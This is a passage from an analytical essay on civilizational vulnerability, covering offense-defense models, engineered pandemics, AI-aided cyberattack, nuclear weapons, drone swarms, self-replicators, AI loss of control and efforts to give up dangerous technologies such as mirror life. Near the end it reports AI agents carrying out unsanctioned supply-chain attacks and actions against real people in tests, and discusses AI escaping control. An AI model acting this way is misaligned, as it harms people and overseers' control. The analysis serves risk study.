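| Preventive policing | The main remedy | Little, and it may make conflict worse | Sometimes | No |
| Global governance | Needed if a state refuses to police its people | The main remedy | The main remedy | Only if it leads to more caution |

He dismisses a halt to all technology as unrealistic and ruinous, but favors delaying particularly dangerous research. He thinks policing and global governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities, though he acknowledges that both could serve tyranny. They do little against surprising strangelets, because by his definition even well-coordinated actors would decide to go ahead.

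Changing what people want would be gentler than surveillance, but it does little against easy nukes. One willing person may be enough, or a few hundred in different cities. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. He treats it as roughly equally likely that an average person could use it to kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is therefore uncertain by several powers of ten.

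Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number of people needed to cause it lies between half the old residual and all of it. Suppose the residual is 8,000 willing people, and the number needed is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on for each higher power of ten. The range from 1 to 8,000 spans about 3.9 powers of ten, and halving the residual removes only 0.3 of them, so the risk falls by about 8%.

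This reasoning fits a technology that everyone can use. If so few people could use it that attempts were rare, and one success were enough to cause the disaster, halving the number of willing people would roughly halve the yearly risk. The average wait for a disaster would then double, for example from one century to two. If the danger is permanent, this only postpones the disaster, but the extra time could be enough to develop a defense. Bostrom makes a similar allowance for the first years after a discovery, when only specialists can use the technology and laboratories can screen their staff.

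Motives matter more when only a few governments hold the weapons. Two nuclear powers that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do would have little reason to strike first. In the global warming case, too many people are tempted. If an act would devastate civilization once half of humanity did it, Bostrom guesses that saving each person less than 1% of yearly income might tempt that many. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2% to tempt them, the change would avert disaster only if the saving fell between 1% and 2%. His guess fits how little most people give to global charity, although he notes that they may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

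### A friendly world or a fragile one

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) proposes a rough opposite of that hypothesis, the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. Both hypotheses could be true, because Nielsen's is only about the end of civilization. New weapons might repeatedly kill a fifth of humanity without ending civilization.

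Nielsen thinks many technology enthusiasts assume a friendly world without arguing for it. To show how that assumption could be wrong, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each thinly coated in inert magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But anyone who produced a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the sand. The burning magnesium would break down the carbon dioxide, releasing oxygen that sustained the fire, which would spread wherever there was sand. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If it works, the inhabitants could easily destroy their world, and the idea would seem absurd to them until they understood why it was possible.

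The example also weakens the common argument that if there were a simple way to destroy the world, chance would already have triggered it. Random events have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, and a person who understands the chemistry can make a dangerous one deliberately. This does not make it likely that the Earth has an equivalent of magnesium sand, but it would be unwise to assume that it has none.

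The urn makes the vulnerable world seem more certain than it is. If every invention had the same independent chance of being a black ball, ruin would eventually be certain, as it would be under a constant yearly risk. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an entry in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, objects that inventions are neither independent nor completely random. Some are defenses that make later discoveries less dangerous, and researchers often know something about a technology's risks before it exists. Bostrom anticipates part of this objection by suggesting that the balls have textures that hint at their color and that strings tie some of them together. His formal statement does not require independent draws. But without independence, endless invention no longer implies certain ruin, because new defenses can keep the total probability of ruin below 100% if they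 reduce the danger of later inventions quickly enough.

Civilization might also collapse without inventing any single technology that destroys it by default. *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, society's systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. In the paper's simplest model, a system needs every one of its parts. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, the whole system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ). A system with a hundred parts that each have a 1% chance of failing therefore has a 63% chance of failing. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from neighbors, while a modern farm may depend on satellites, specialized chips and remote servers that thousands of other farms also use.

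Complete collapse also requires that people be unable to return to simpler systems, and that failures either spread from one system to another or have a common cause. Failures must also be rare enough for dangerous complexity to build up between them, so moderate spending on safety could make the eventual collapse worse by making failures rarer. Manheim's best example is the 2011 tsunami in Japan, after which carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. This shows that dependence can stay hidden, but not that it could destroy civilization. Manheim also accepts that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be. Investment in resilient technology would reduce this kind of danger, but policing and better motives would not, since nobody has to intend any harm.

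### What could count as evidence?

Nielsen notes that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers all future technologies. Even a cheap invention that wiped out humanity would not prove that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. No invention has yet killed 15% of humanity, which is some evidence, but only about the technologies people have already had. Survivorship bias weakens this evidence much less than it weakens the evidence from the Earth's survival, because such a disaster would leave billions of people to remember it.

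We could learn more from near misses, but experts interpret them very differently. One estimate that Bostrom cites, based on Cold War incidents, puts the chance that the superpowers would avoid nuclear war below 50%. The scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability of war was always very low.

It may be more informative to ask what prevents mass destruction in each case. Using a Brookings study, Nielsen estimates that an American B83 nuclear bomb costs only about $8,000 per kiloton of explosive power in 2023 dollars. Explosive power is therefore cheap, and most groups lack nuclear weapons because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to obtain. A much easier way to enrich uranium would make the vulnerable world hypothesis more plausible, while a cheap defense developed before the weapon it counters would make it less plausible. The danger can also change without any new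 invention. For example, whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on how much immunity people already have.

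## Which dangerous technologies would remain, and would attack or defense have the advantage?

A civilization that keeps inventing will eventually reach technological maturity, the state in which it has developed nearly every technology that physics allows. Few new dangerous technologies could then come as a surprise, but people would still have to live with the ones they had already discovered.

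In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability opens when an easy way to cause mass destruction appears, and closes when protection becomes affordable or people lose the ability to do the damage. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently, and he suggests that nuclear weapons may be such a case.

A danger therefore persists at maturity if physics permits the weapon and the best possible defense still leaves attackers a real chance. Most defenses today fall short for lack of money, skill or political will, and any of these could change. A limit in physics could not. Six dangers look capable of lasting that long: engineered pandemics, cyberattack, nuclear weapons, drone swarms, self-replicating machines and AI that escapes control. (Weapons that could cross between stars matter mainly for plans to settle space.)

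### What the offense-defense balance measures

Political scientists first used the idea of an offense-defense balance to explain when states conquer one another, and they still disagree about how to measure it. In 1978 Robert Jervis defined the balance by both how much an attacker's spending achieves against a defender's and how much a side gains by moving first. One can favor defense while the other favors attack. For example, two nuclear powers may be unable to conquer each other however much they spend, yet each may gain a great deal by firing first.

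Most later writers keep only the part about spending. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's deployed forces. Sean Lynn-Jones uses a similar ratio but treats it as fixed, so if $3 million of attacking forces beats $1 million of defenses, $6 million must beat $2 million. Stephen Van Evera suggests asking how likely a determined attacker is to conquer a country with comparable resources. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether there is a meaningful balance at all.

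*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) combines the spending definitions in a function F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who invests D. The function can be used to find the spending ratio needed for a certain level of success, or the success that a certain ratio produces. Either answer may change as both sides spend more, which a fixed ratio does not show. For example, France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have closed it.

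A larger advantage for attackers can sometimes leave states better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, and worst when attackers have a moderate one, because they then build large arsenals and still fight large wars. A large advantage for attackers makes war likely, but usually shorter and less damaging. That last result can't apply to a weapon that kills most people in a single use.

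### When more spending helps attackers first

Suppose a program contains N flaws that nobody has found. An attacker and a defender each search at random, and one unit of effort finds one flaw. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, which security researchers call zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate the expected number as

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the attacker's position first improves and then collapses, as the middle column shows:

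| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable if the defender fixes only 40% in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 30 | 21 | 26 |
| 50 | 25 | 40 |
| 70 | 21 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 58 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 |

When attacker and defender both put little effort into searching, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can exploit nearly everything it finds. As both search harder, the defender eventually finds almost all the flaws, leaving few for the attacker to exploit.

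Ground invasions follow the same pattern in their model. In one example, a front has ten points, each with room for one unit of troops, and an attacker needs twice the defender's local strength to break through. The defender spreads out because it doesn't know where the attack will come, while the attacker concentrates. With equal armies, the largest breakthrough comes when each side has two or three units. Once each has five, the defender can put half a unit at every point, and the attacker can't break through anywhere.

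Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern. Attacks on a fully defended point must fail. With enough spending, the defender must be able to fully defend every point. At some lower level of spending, attackers must find gaps. And the attack as a whole must achieve something if it succeeds at any point, and otherwise fail.

The forecast for software also depends on assumptions that can fail. One is that programmers don't add flaws faster than defenders remove them. If the two sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might with similar AI tools, the defender does better than the table shows. But the model also assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds before attackers can use it. If it fixes only a share p in time, equal effort x (up to N) leaves x(1 − px/N) usable flaws. When p is half or less, that number never falls as both sides search harder.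 The last column of the table shows a case with p at 40%.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work. Whether attack or defense has the advantage there depends on what counts as a point of attack. If every possible germ counts, vaccines can never cover them all, because the attacker can design another. But there are far fewer ways for a germ to travel from one body to the next, and if those are the points of attack, a defender might block them all.

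### Winning each contest and losing anyway

These measures leave out the number of attempts, as a simpler formula shows. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability A/(A + mD), where A and D are the attacker's and defender's spending and m is the defender's advantage. With equal spending and m = 100, one attempt succeeds about 1% of the time, and an attacker would have to outspend the defender a hundred to one for an even chance. Defense dominates by any of the usual definitions. But the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − (100/101)^100, or about 63%, so a civilization that a single breach would destroy would probably not survive them.

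The danger comes from many attackers who can each afford a serious attempt, or from one who can repeat an attempt at almost no cost, as with software. Splitting one budget into 100 small attempts wouldn't have the same effect, because each would have a hundredth of the chance of success and the total chance would stay at about 1%.

The chance of surviving n attempts is roughly exp(−nA/(mD)). To keep the total risk from 100 attempts to 1%, m must be about 10,000, compared with 100 for a single attempt. If attempts continue forever at a steady rate, a fixed advantage leaves the same risk every year, so lasting safety requires the advantage to keep growing or the attempts to become rarer.

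Real attempts are not independent. A failed attack may expose the attacker and teach the defender, which lowers the odds that later attacks succeed, although attackers learn too. If all 100 attempts relied on the same hidden weakness, they would succeed or fail together, and the total risk would be closer to 1% than to 63%.

### Engineered pandemics

A pathogen reproduces itself, so an attacker only has to release it once and the victims spread it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an engineered pathogen could spread faster than natural ones, resist treatment, lie dormant for longer and kill almost everyone it infects. Without major preparations, a single release could kill most people on Earth.

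Vaccines usually come after someone has identified the germ, which gives the attacker a head start. Physical defenses can work before then. Respirators and air filters catch particles whatever genes they carry, and far-UVC light, a short-wavelength ultraviolet, damages microbes in the air of occupied rooms. If each infected person would otherwise infect R others, and protection stops a share e of transmissions, the outbreak shrinks once R(1 − e) falls below one. Protection must therefore stop over 93% of transmissions for a disease about as contagious as measles, with R near 15, and over 98% for an engineered disease with an R of 50. Two independent layers that each stop 90% would together stop 99%.

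No known physical law prevents people from reaching such figures, but it is hard to protect people everywhere, because they eat together and take off their masks at home. Germs can also travel in water, food or insects, and some microbes tolerate much more ultraviolet light than others. A long delay before symptoms would be especially dangerous, because stockpiled equipment is useless until someone notices the outbreak. Defenses that run all the time, such as air cleaning and routine monitoring for unfamiliar pathogens, don't depend on someone noticing it first. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image molecules, would be even harder to defend against, since the immune system would have little ability to fight them.

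It remains unclear how much AI helps attackers here. The best direct evidence is a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks relevant to making viruses. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

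Those percentages correspond to about four and five people. By a standard calculation, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by more than three quarters to AI nearly tripling it. The trial is good evidence that the models of that time did not make most novices competent, but poor evidence about smaller effects or experts. Nobody appears to have repeated it with the stronger models of 2026.

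Developers can remove dangerous biology from a model's training data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, examined this safeguard in protein models that anyone can download. AISI found the safeguard effective, but not necessarily durable once users train the model further.

### Cyberattack

One flaw in popular software can expose millions of machines, and copying an attack takes almost no effort. The best defense is to remove flaws before attackers find them and to limit what an intruder can reach. There is no obvious physical limit to how good this defense can get. Programmers can already prove mathematically that some software does exactly what its specification requires, though a proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong, the chip is faulty or an employee hands over a password.

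AI has quickly made cyberattacks easier. AISI measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had far exceeded both trends. AISI also found that Mythos Preview succeeds 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

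The institute also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It completed another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. These networks were small and undefended, and the model began with access to them, so the results don't show how well it would do against active defenders.

Defenders get the best models first, but only by a few months. AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, match closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

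Defenders have used their lead mostly to find flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected companies and researchers access to its model to do this. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that the project found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. An AI tool that Microsoft tested on the core of the Linux operating system took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw.

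Repairs have been much slower. By May 22, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs, according to its own count, quoted on Openwall (2026), a forum for security specialists. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports 75 known repairs for 530 serious flaws and says some software maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

These counts are early, and repairs may have caught up since. Anthropic notes that the industry normally waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, so published counts lag behind the work. But in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier finds something "fishy" in the data, objects that Anthropic won't release the details, and denies that its model finds flaws better than others do.

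The editorial cites a study, independent of Anthropic, in which companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. All these shares are well below half, and if they stayed there, better search tools would keep helping attackers in the amended model.

Two flaws called PHP2Shell had sat for over a decade in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026) recounts that one security firm found them in August with an OpenAI model, and another found them independently within days using a Google model. This suggests that AI tools tend to find the same flaws, which should favor defenders, but only if they act on those flaws before attackers do. In this case, the official patch appeared only on October 21, four days after a cloud provider had detected an attempted attack. After publication, attempts began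 within 19 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026).

Industry figures in The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities From Months* support the same conclusion. Attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018 and about seven in 2025, while the median time organizations took to install patches recently rose from 32 days to 43.

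The damage so far has grown more slowly than the number of known flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast flaws are discovered and exploited. Monthly disclosures roughly doubled in the first half of the year, but hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws. The number of zero-days in use rose from eight a month in 2025 to eleven in 2026, and reached 22 in August. The editorial infers that defenders have at least a temporary advantage. That is probably right for the average flaw, but when so many systems run the same code, the worst flaw matters more than the average one.

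### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear attacker needs only one warhead to get through to destroy a city, and no known material or machine can protect a city from a direct hit. Interceptors can shoot missiles down, but growth favors the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard model in which A missiles face D interceptors, spread evenly among them:

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its missile, and every missile that gets through hits its target. If 100 missiles face 100 interceptors, ten get through on average. If both sides build ten times as many, 100 get through. To let only one through on average, the defender needs two interceptors per missile against 100 missiles and three per missile against 1,000.

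Defenders could avoid this problem only with a solid wall of interceptors, but the interceptors would collide with or destroy one another long before they formed one. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is a warship under fire, but the same problem applies to a city.

Deterrence and limits on arsenals have therefore provided most of the protection, and the AI transition could weaken both. The explosive power of the world's weapons grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a much larger industrial base could multiply it again. According to the paper, today's arsenals are unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter (other researchers are less confident), but arsenals many times larger would be much more likely to.

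An effective shield might also make it safe for its owner to strike first, and a rival that expected the shield might attack before the shield was ready. So a technology that helps the defender in a single exchange can still make war more likely, which is why Jervis's second component matters.

### Drone swarms

Cheap autonomous drones let an attacker strike many targets at once and accept losing most of the swarm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that one lethal drone the size of a large beetle for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. A footnote gives each drone a space of 4 by 4 by 2 centimeters but miscalculates the volume as 16 cubic centimeters instead of 32. With the correct figure, eight billion drones would roughly fill the hangar, so somebody could still store such an arsenal in secret.

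The best defense against a drone swarm may be another swarm. Unlike interceptor missiles, defensive drones can hover over one area, coordinate their movements and attack several intruders in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, though far from certain, that defensive drones could fill the air around a target and eventually reverse the attacker's advantage. Defenders also benefit from the limits of tiny drones, which carry little energy and cannot fly far or break through a solid wall. But people can't stay behind walls indefinitely, and a larger vehicle could carry the swarm close to them.

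### Self-replicating machines

Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. Living cells already do something like this, which suggests that engineers could eventually build tiny machines that copy themselves and have no natural predators. Fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week. If a gram of machines doubled every week and nothing stopped them, they would exceed a trillion tons after 60 weeks, roughly the dry mass of all life on Earth.

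Robert Freitas calculated in 2000 that self-replicating nanomachines feeding on living things could not be both fast and hidden, because taking molecules apart and rebuilding them releases heat. A population slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 degrees Celsius would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would run hotter, so satellites could detect them sooner. Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler argued in 2004 that precise manufacturing doesn't need free-roaming replicators. A stationary desktop factory could do the work, which makes an accident unlikely and deliberate misuse the greater worry.

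The attacker here faces a physical limit that defenders can exploit to detect the machines. Defenders would still have to reach and destroy them in soil and oceans, perhaps with replicators of their own, which would add another danger. This is all theoretical, because nobody has built either side's machines.

### AI that escapes control

An AI system can copy itself, work faster than people and use any of the other weapons on this list. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, classify loss of control by how severe and how hard to reverse it is. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as when humanity dies out.

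As a defense, they recommend restricting the settings in which a system works, the tools it can reach, and what it may do with those tools without asking permission. Every AI system needs chips and electricity, so people can in principle shut it down unless it has spread to hardware they don't control. But nothing guarantees that overseers will understand a system more capable than they are, and other AI systems that help them could have the same faults.

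Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. Even perfectly aligned systems could malfunction, so people would have to keep preventing a loss of control indefinitely. The argument is theoretical and includes no probabilities. Occasional malfunctions also wouldn't necessarily prove fatal eventually, because if many independent systems were working properly, they might contain one that was not.

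AI systems already fail in small ways. In a summary of its tests in September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that others install, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. In a separate cyber test, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. These look like no more than deviations, but they occurred under professional supervision.

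### Why early balances may not last

Much of the attacker's present advantage in software comes from decades of old code that nobody had examined closely. AI tools can work through that backlog once, and it won't return unless new code has as many flaws. In biology, the present situation understates the attacker's potential advantage, because a shortage of skilled people currently protects everyone from a weapon that may already favor the attacker. The trial of novices measures that shortage, so even a thoroughly reassuring result would be weak evidence about a world where expertise is easy to obtain.

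The last column below is therefore a judgment about the best defenses that seem physically possible, and assumes that people actually build them.

| Danger | Balance now | What could change it | Likely balance at maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | Attack, for those with the skill | Cheap expertise; clean air and barriers that are always in place | Defense, if it covers nearly everyone |
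| Cyberattack | Attack, where repairs are slow | Automatic repair; provably correct software | Defense |
| Nuclear weapons | Attack, restrained by deterrence and scarce materials | Much larger arsenals; easier production | Attack |
| Drone swarms | Attack | Defensive swarms | Uncertain |
| Self-replicating machines | None yet exist | Monitoring for waste heat; defensive machines | Uncertain |
| Escaped AI | Defense, while people control the hardware | Greater capability; wider permissions | Uncertain |

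A civilization also has to survive the period before these technologies mature. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, software is most exposed when defenders are halfway to finding every vulnerability, and rapid progress could bring the world to that point before repairs speed up. The order in which technologies arrive therefore matters, and advocates of "defensive acceleration" have built a political program on this idea. If air filters reached every building ten years after cheap bioweapons appeared, they would come too late, even if defense would have the advantage once both technologies were mature.

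Even a defensive advantage at technological maturity would not be enough to ensure safety if a single successful attack could be fatal. A defender with a hundredfold advantage would still need to keep serious attempts rare. No comparable advantage is in sight against nuclear weapons, so safety from them depends almost entirely on how many actors are able to attempt an attack.

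## Could dangerous capabilities be given up for good?

Where no defense is good enough, the surest protection is for nobody to have the weapon. People who propose giving up a technology may mean different things. They may want to halt all technological progress, to ban a particular weapon or organism while leaving the surrounding science alone, or only to delay a technology. They may also want differential technological development, a principle Bostrom proposed in 2002, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones so that the protection arrives first.

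OpenAI and Anthropic paused some AI training in 2026, but both kept their models, staff and computers and meant to resume, so the pauses are little evidence about whether anyone can give up a technology permanently. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September and said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

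### Joy's case and Bostrom's reply

Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for permanent restraint in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials, but Joy feared that with these technologies knowledge alone might be enough for mass destruction, and companies were spreading that knowledge because it was profitable.

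Joy reached his conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Escaping into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow those who left. Shields would come too late and would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. Eric Drexler had suggested a kind of immune system made of tiny machines to protect the living world from runaway replicators, and Joy answered that nothing could prevent it from attacking the living world. That left relinquishment, which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Joy dismissed defenses too quickly, since some, such as air filters, cannot attack the people they protect. His argument is stronger for weapons that have no harmless countermeasure.

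Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. These weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so developing them would have created new threats to the United States. He admitted that verifying such restraint would be hard, especially when forbidden work resembles legitimate work. Radioactivity reveals a nuclear test, but commercial genetics has no equivalent signal. He therefore expected inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets, and wanted scientists to take an oath and report violations.

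*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply to Joy, called his thoughts about relinquishment "unrealistic". Bostrom agrees that stopping all technological development is unrealistic. He counts scientific ideas and ways of organizing people as technology, so a complete halt would require people nearly everywhere to stop inventing. Even if they did, the result would be permanent stagnation, which he considers an existential catastrophe. But Joy was asking for less than a complete halt, and Bostrom accepts that narrower restraint can make sense.

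Bostrom's example is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that could use less energy and a smaller plant. It might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would weaken one of the main barriers to building a bomb. He suggests another narrow measure for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order and nobody else could buy a synthesis machine.

Even a narrow ban cannot rely on secrecy. In Bostrom's imagined world where nuclear bombs are easy to make, Szilard can persuade other physicists to stop publishing only if he tells them why, which spreads the secret to more people. A permanent ban therefore has to hold among people who know how to break it or could work it out.

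Differential technological development avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to give up a technology forever. For the same reason, Bostrom says that on its own it does not remove dangers where attack keeps the advantage even at technological maturity. Nielsen adds that its supporters have not worked out how to make it profitable, since safety is a public good. He considers a tax on harmful technologies, perhaps an "AI danger tax", but it is difficult to set a tax on harm that has not happened yet. Nielsen used to believe that societies should ban products such as leaded gasoline but never the basic research behind them. He now doubts that this rule can last forever.

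### Mirror life

Since 2024, biologists have been trying to give up the ability to make mirror bacteria before anyone has it. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse everything at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

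Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that nobody should create mirror bacteria. The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of those in natural ones. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses that kill bacteria. A mirror bacterium might escape both. It could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species with few predators. The 38 scientists think this is plausible but not certain, and most were skeptical at first. They don't trust containment, because laboratories have accidents and other people could remove any safeguards built into the organism. Nobody could distribute mirror antibiotics throughout the world's ecosystems either.

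They recommend that nobody create mirror organisms or fund attempts to do so, unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary. That condition would allow people to lift the ban if the fear turned out to be mistaken. They would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules, since these have medical uses and chemists can make them without a mirror organism.

Some of the signatories were giving up their own research goal. Adamala and Glass recall in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they started working toward a mirror cell around 2018. Public agencies in the United States, China and Europe had funded related work, and a 2019 American grant provided $4 million to design and build mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that researchers have since scaled back or abandoned these projects. The signatories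 believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, but no inspector has verified this.

Over the next two years, several American funders refused to support the creation of mirror life. Participants at a 2025 conference at Asilomar, California, signed a statement against creating it unless research showed convincingly that the risks were not severe. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a global moratorium, and *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for agreed "red lines" well before the technology becomes feasible.

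In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, as part of a policy on research that makes biological agents more dangerous. According to a footnote, stopping all such work, whoever pays for it, would take further legislation. The policy also exempts most purely computational research, including work that designs new biological agents. In The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, hosts of a September 2026 conference in Singapore write that no binding global ban exists.

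The molecular biologist Ting Zhu (2025) thinks restrictions on basic research are premature. Since 2016 his group has been trying to build a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, and it is still years from finishing. The group needed nearly four years to synthesize one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. A whole cell would need hundreds or thousands of components, many of which nobody has characterized. Zhu compares an early ban to outlawing alternating current long before cities had electricity. He also questions the danger, arguing that some of the sugar chains in living cells vary in handedness, so immune systems might notice a mirror bacterium more readily than they notice isolated mirror proteins.

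Other critics agree with him. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* quotes the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall, who calls the concerns "very theoretical", and David Van Valen, who considers most of them "overblown". Van Valen founded a company that develops mirror-image drugs. This doesn't make him wrong, but it suggests how banning a capability can create opponents among people who do useful, closely related research.

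Zhu says that forbidding organisms that could endanger people should be uncontroversial, and Adamala and colleagues want no new limits on most of the chemistry he values. They disagree mainly about when to act. Zhu would wait to write the rules until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts, because a mirror cell would still be much harder to make. The year after he proposed this, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported SpudCell, which they had assembled from non-living components. It copies its genome, grows and divides for a few generations. The Singapore hosts say it isn't alive, so scientists could dispute whether it passes Zhu's checkpoint, which would make the checkpoint much less useful.

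Some of this disagreement could be tested. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that experiments could show whether immune systems would detect mirror bacteria. His center has proposed studies that would not bring anyone closer to creating the bacteria.

### Earlier attempts at restraint

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, a decision Joy admired, and this led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own program, largely through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior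 scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The United States lost little by giving up these weapons because it still had nuclear ones, but its restraint did not stop the Soviet Union from building them.

In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to temporarily suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Few laboratories could do the work, and they seem to have complied. At the first Asilomar conference, in 1975, scientists replaced the moratorium with safety rules. The technique soon produced human insulin, and the prospect of such benefits would have tempted people to break a permanent ban.

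In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies lost little, because they had other ways to disable soldiers and could keep lasers that measure distance or dazzle temporarily. Many countries have also banned human reproductive cloning since scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person. Cloning was very unreliable (Dolly was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs), and would-be parents had better options. Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so the technical barrier is falling, and preventing human cloning will depend more on the bans.

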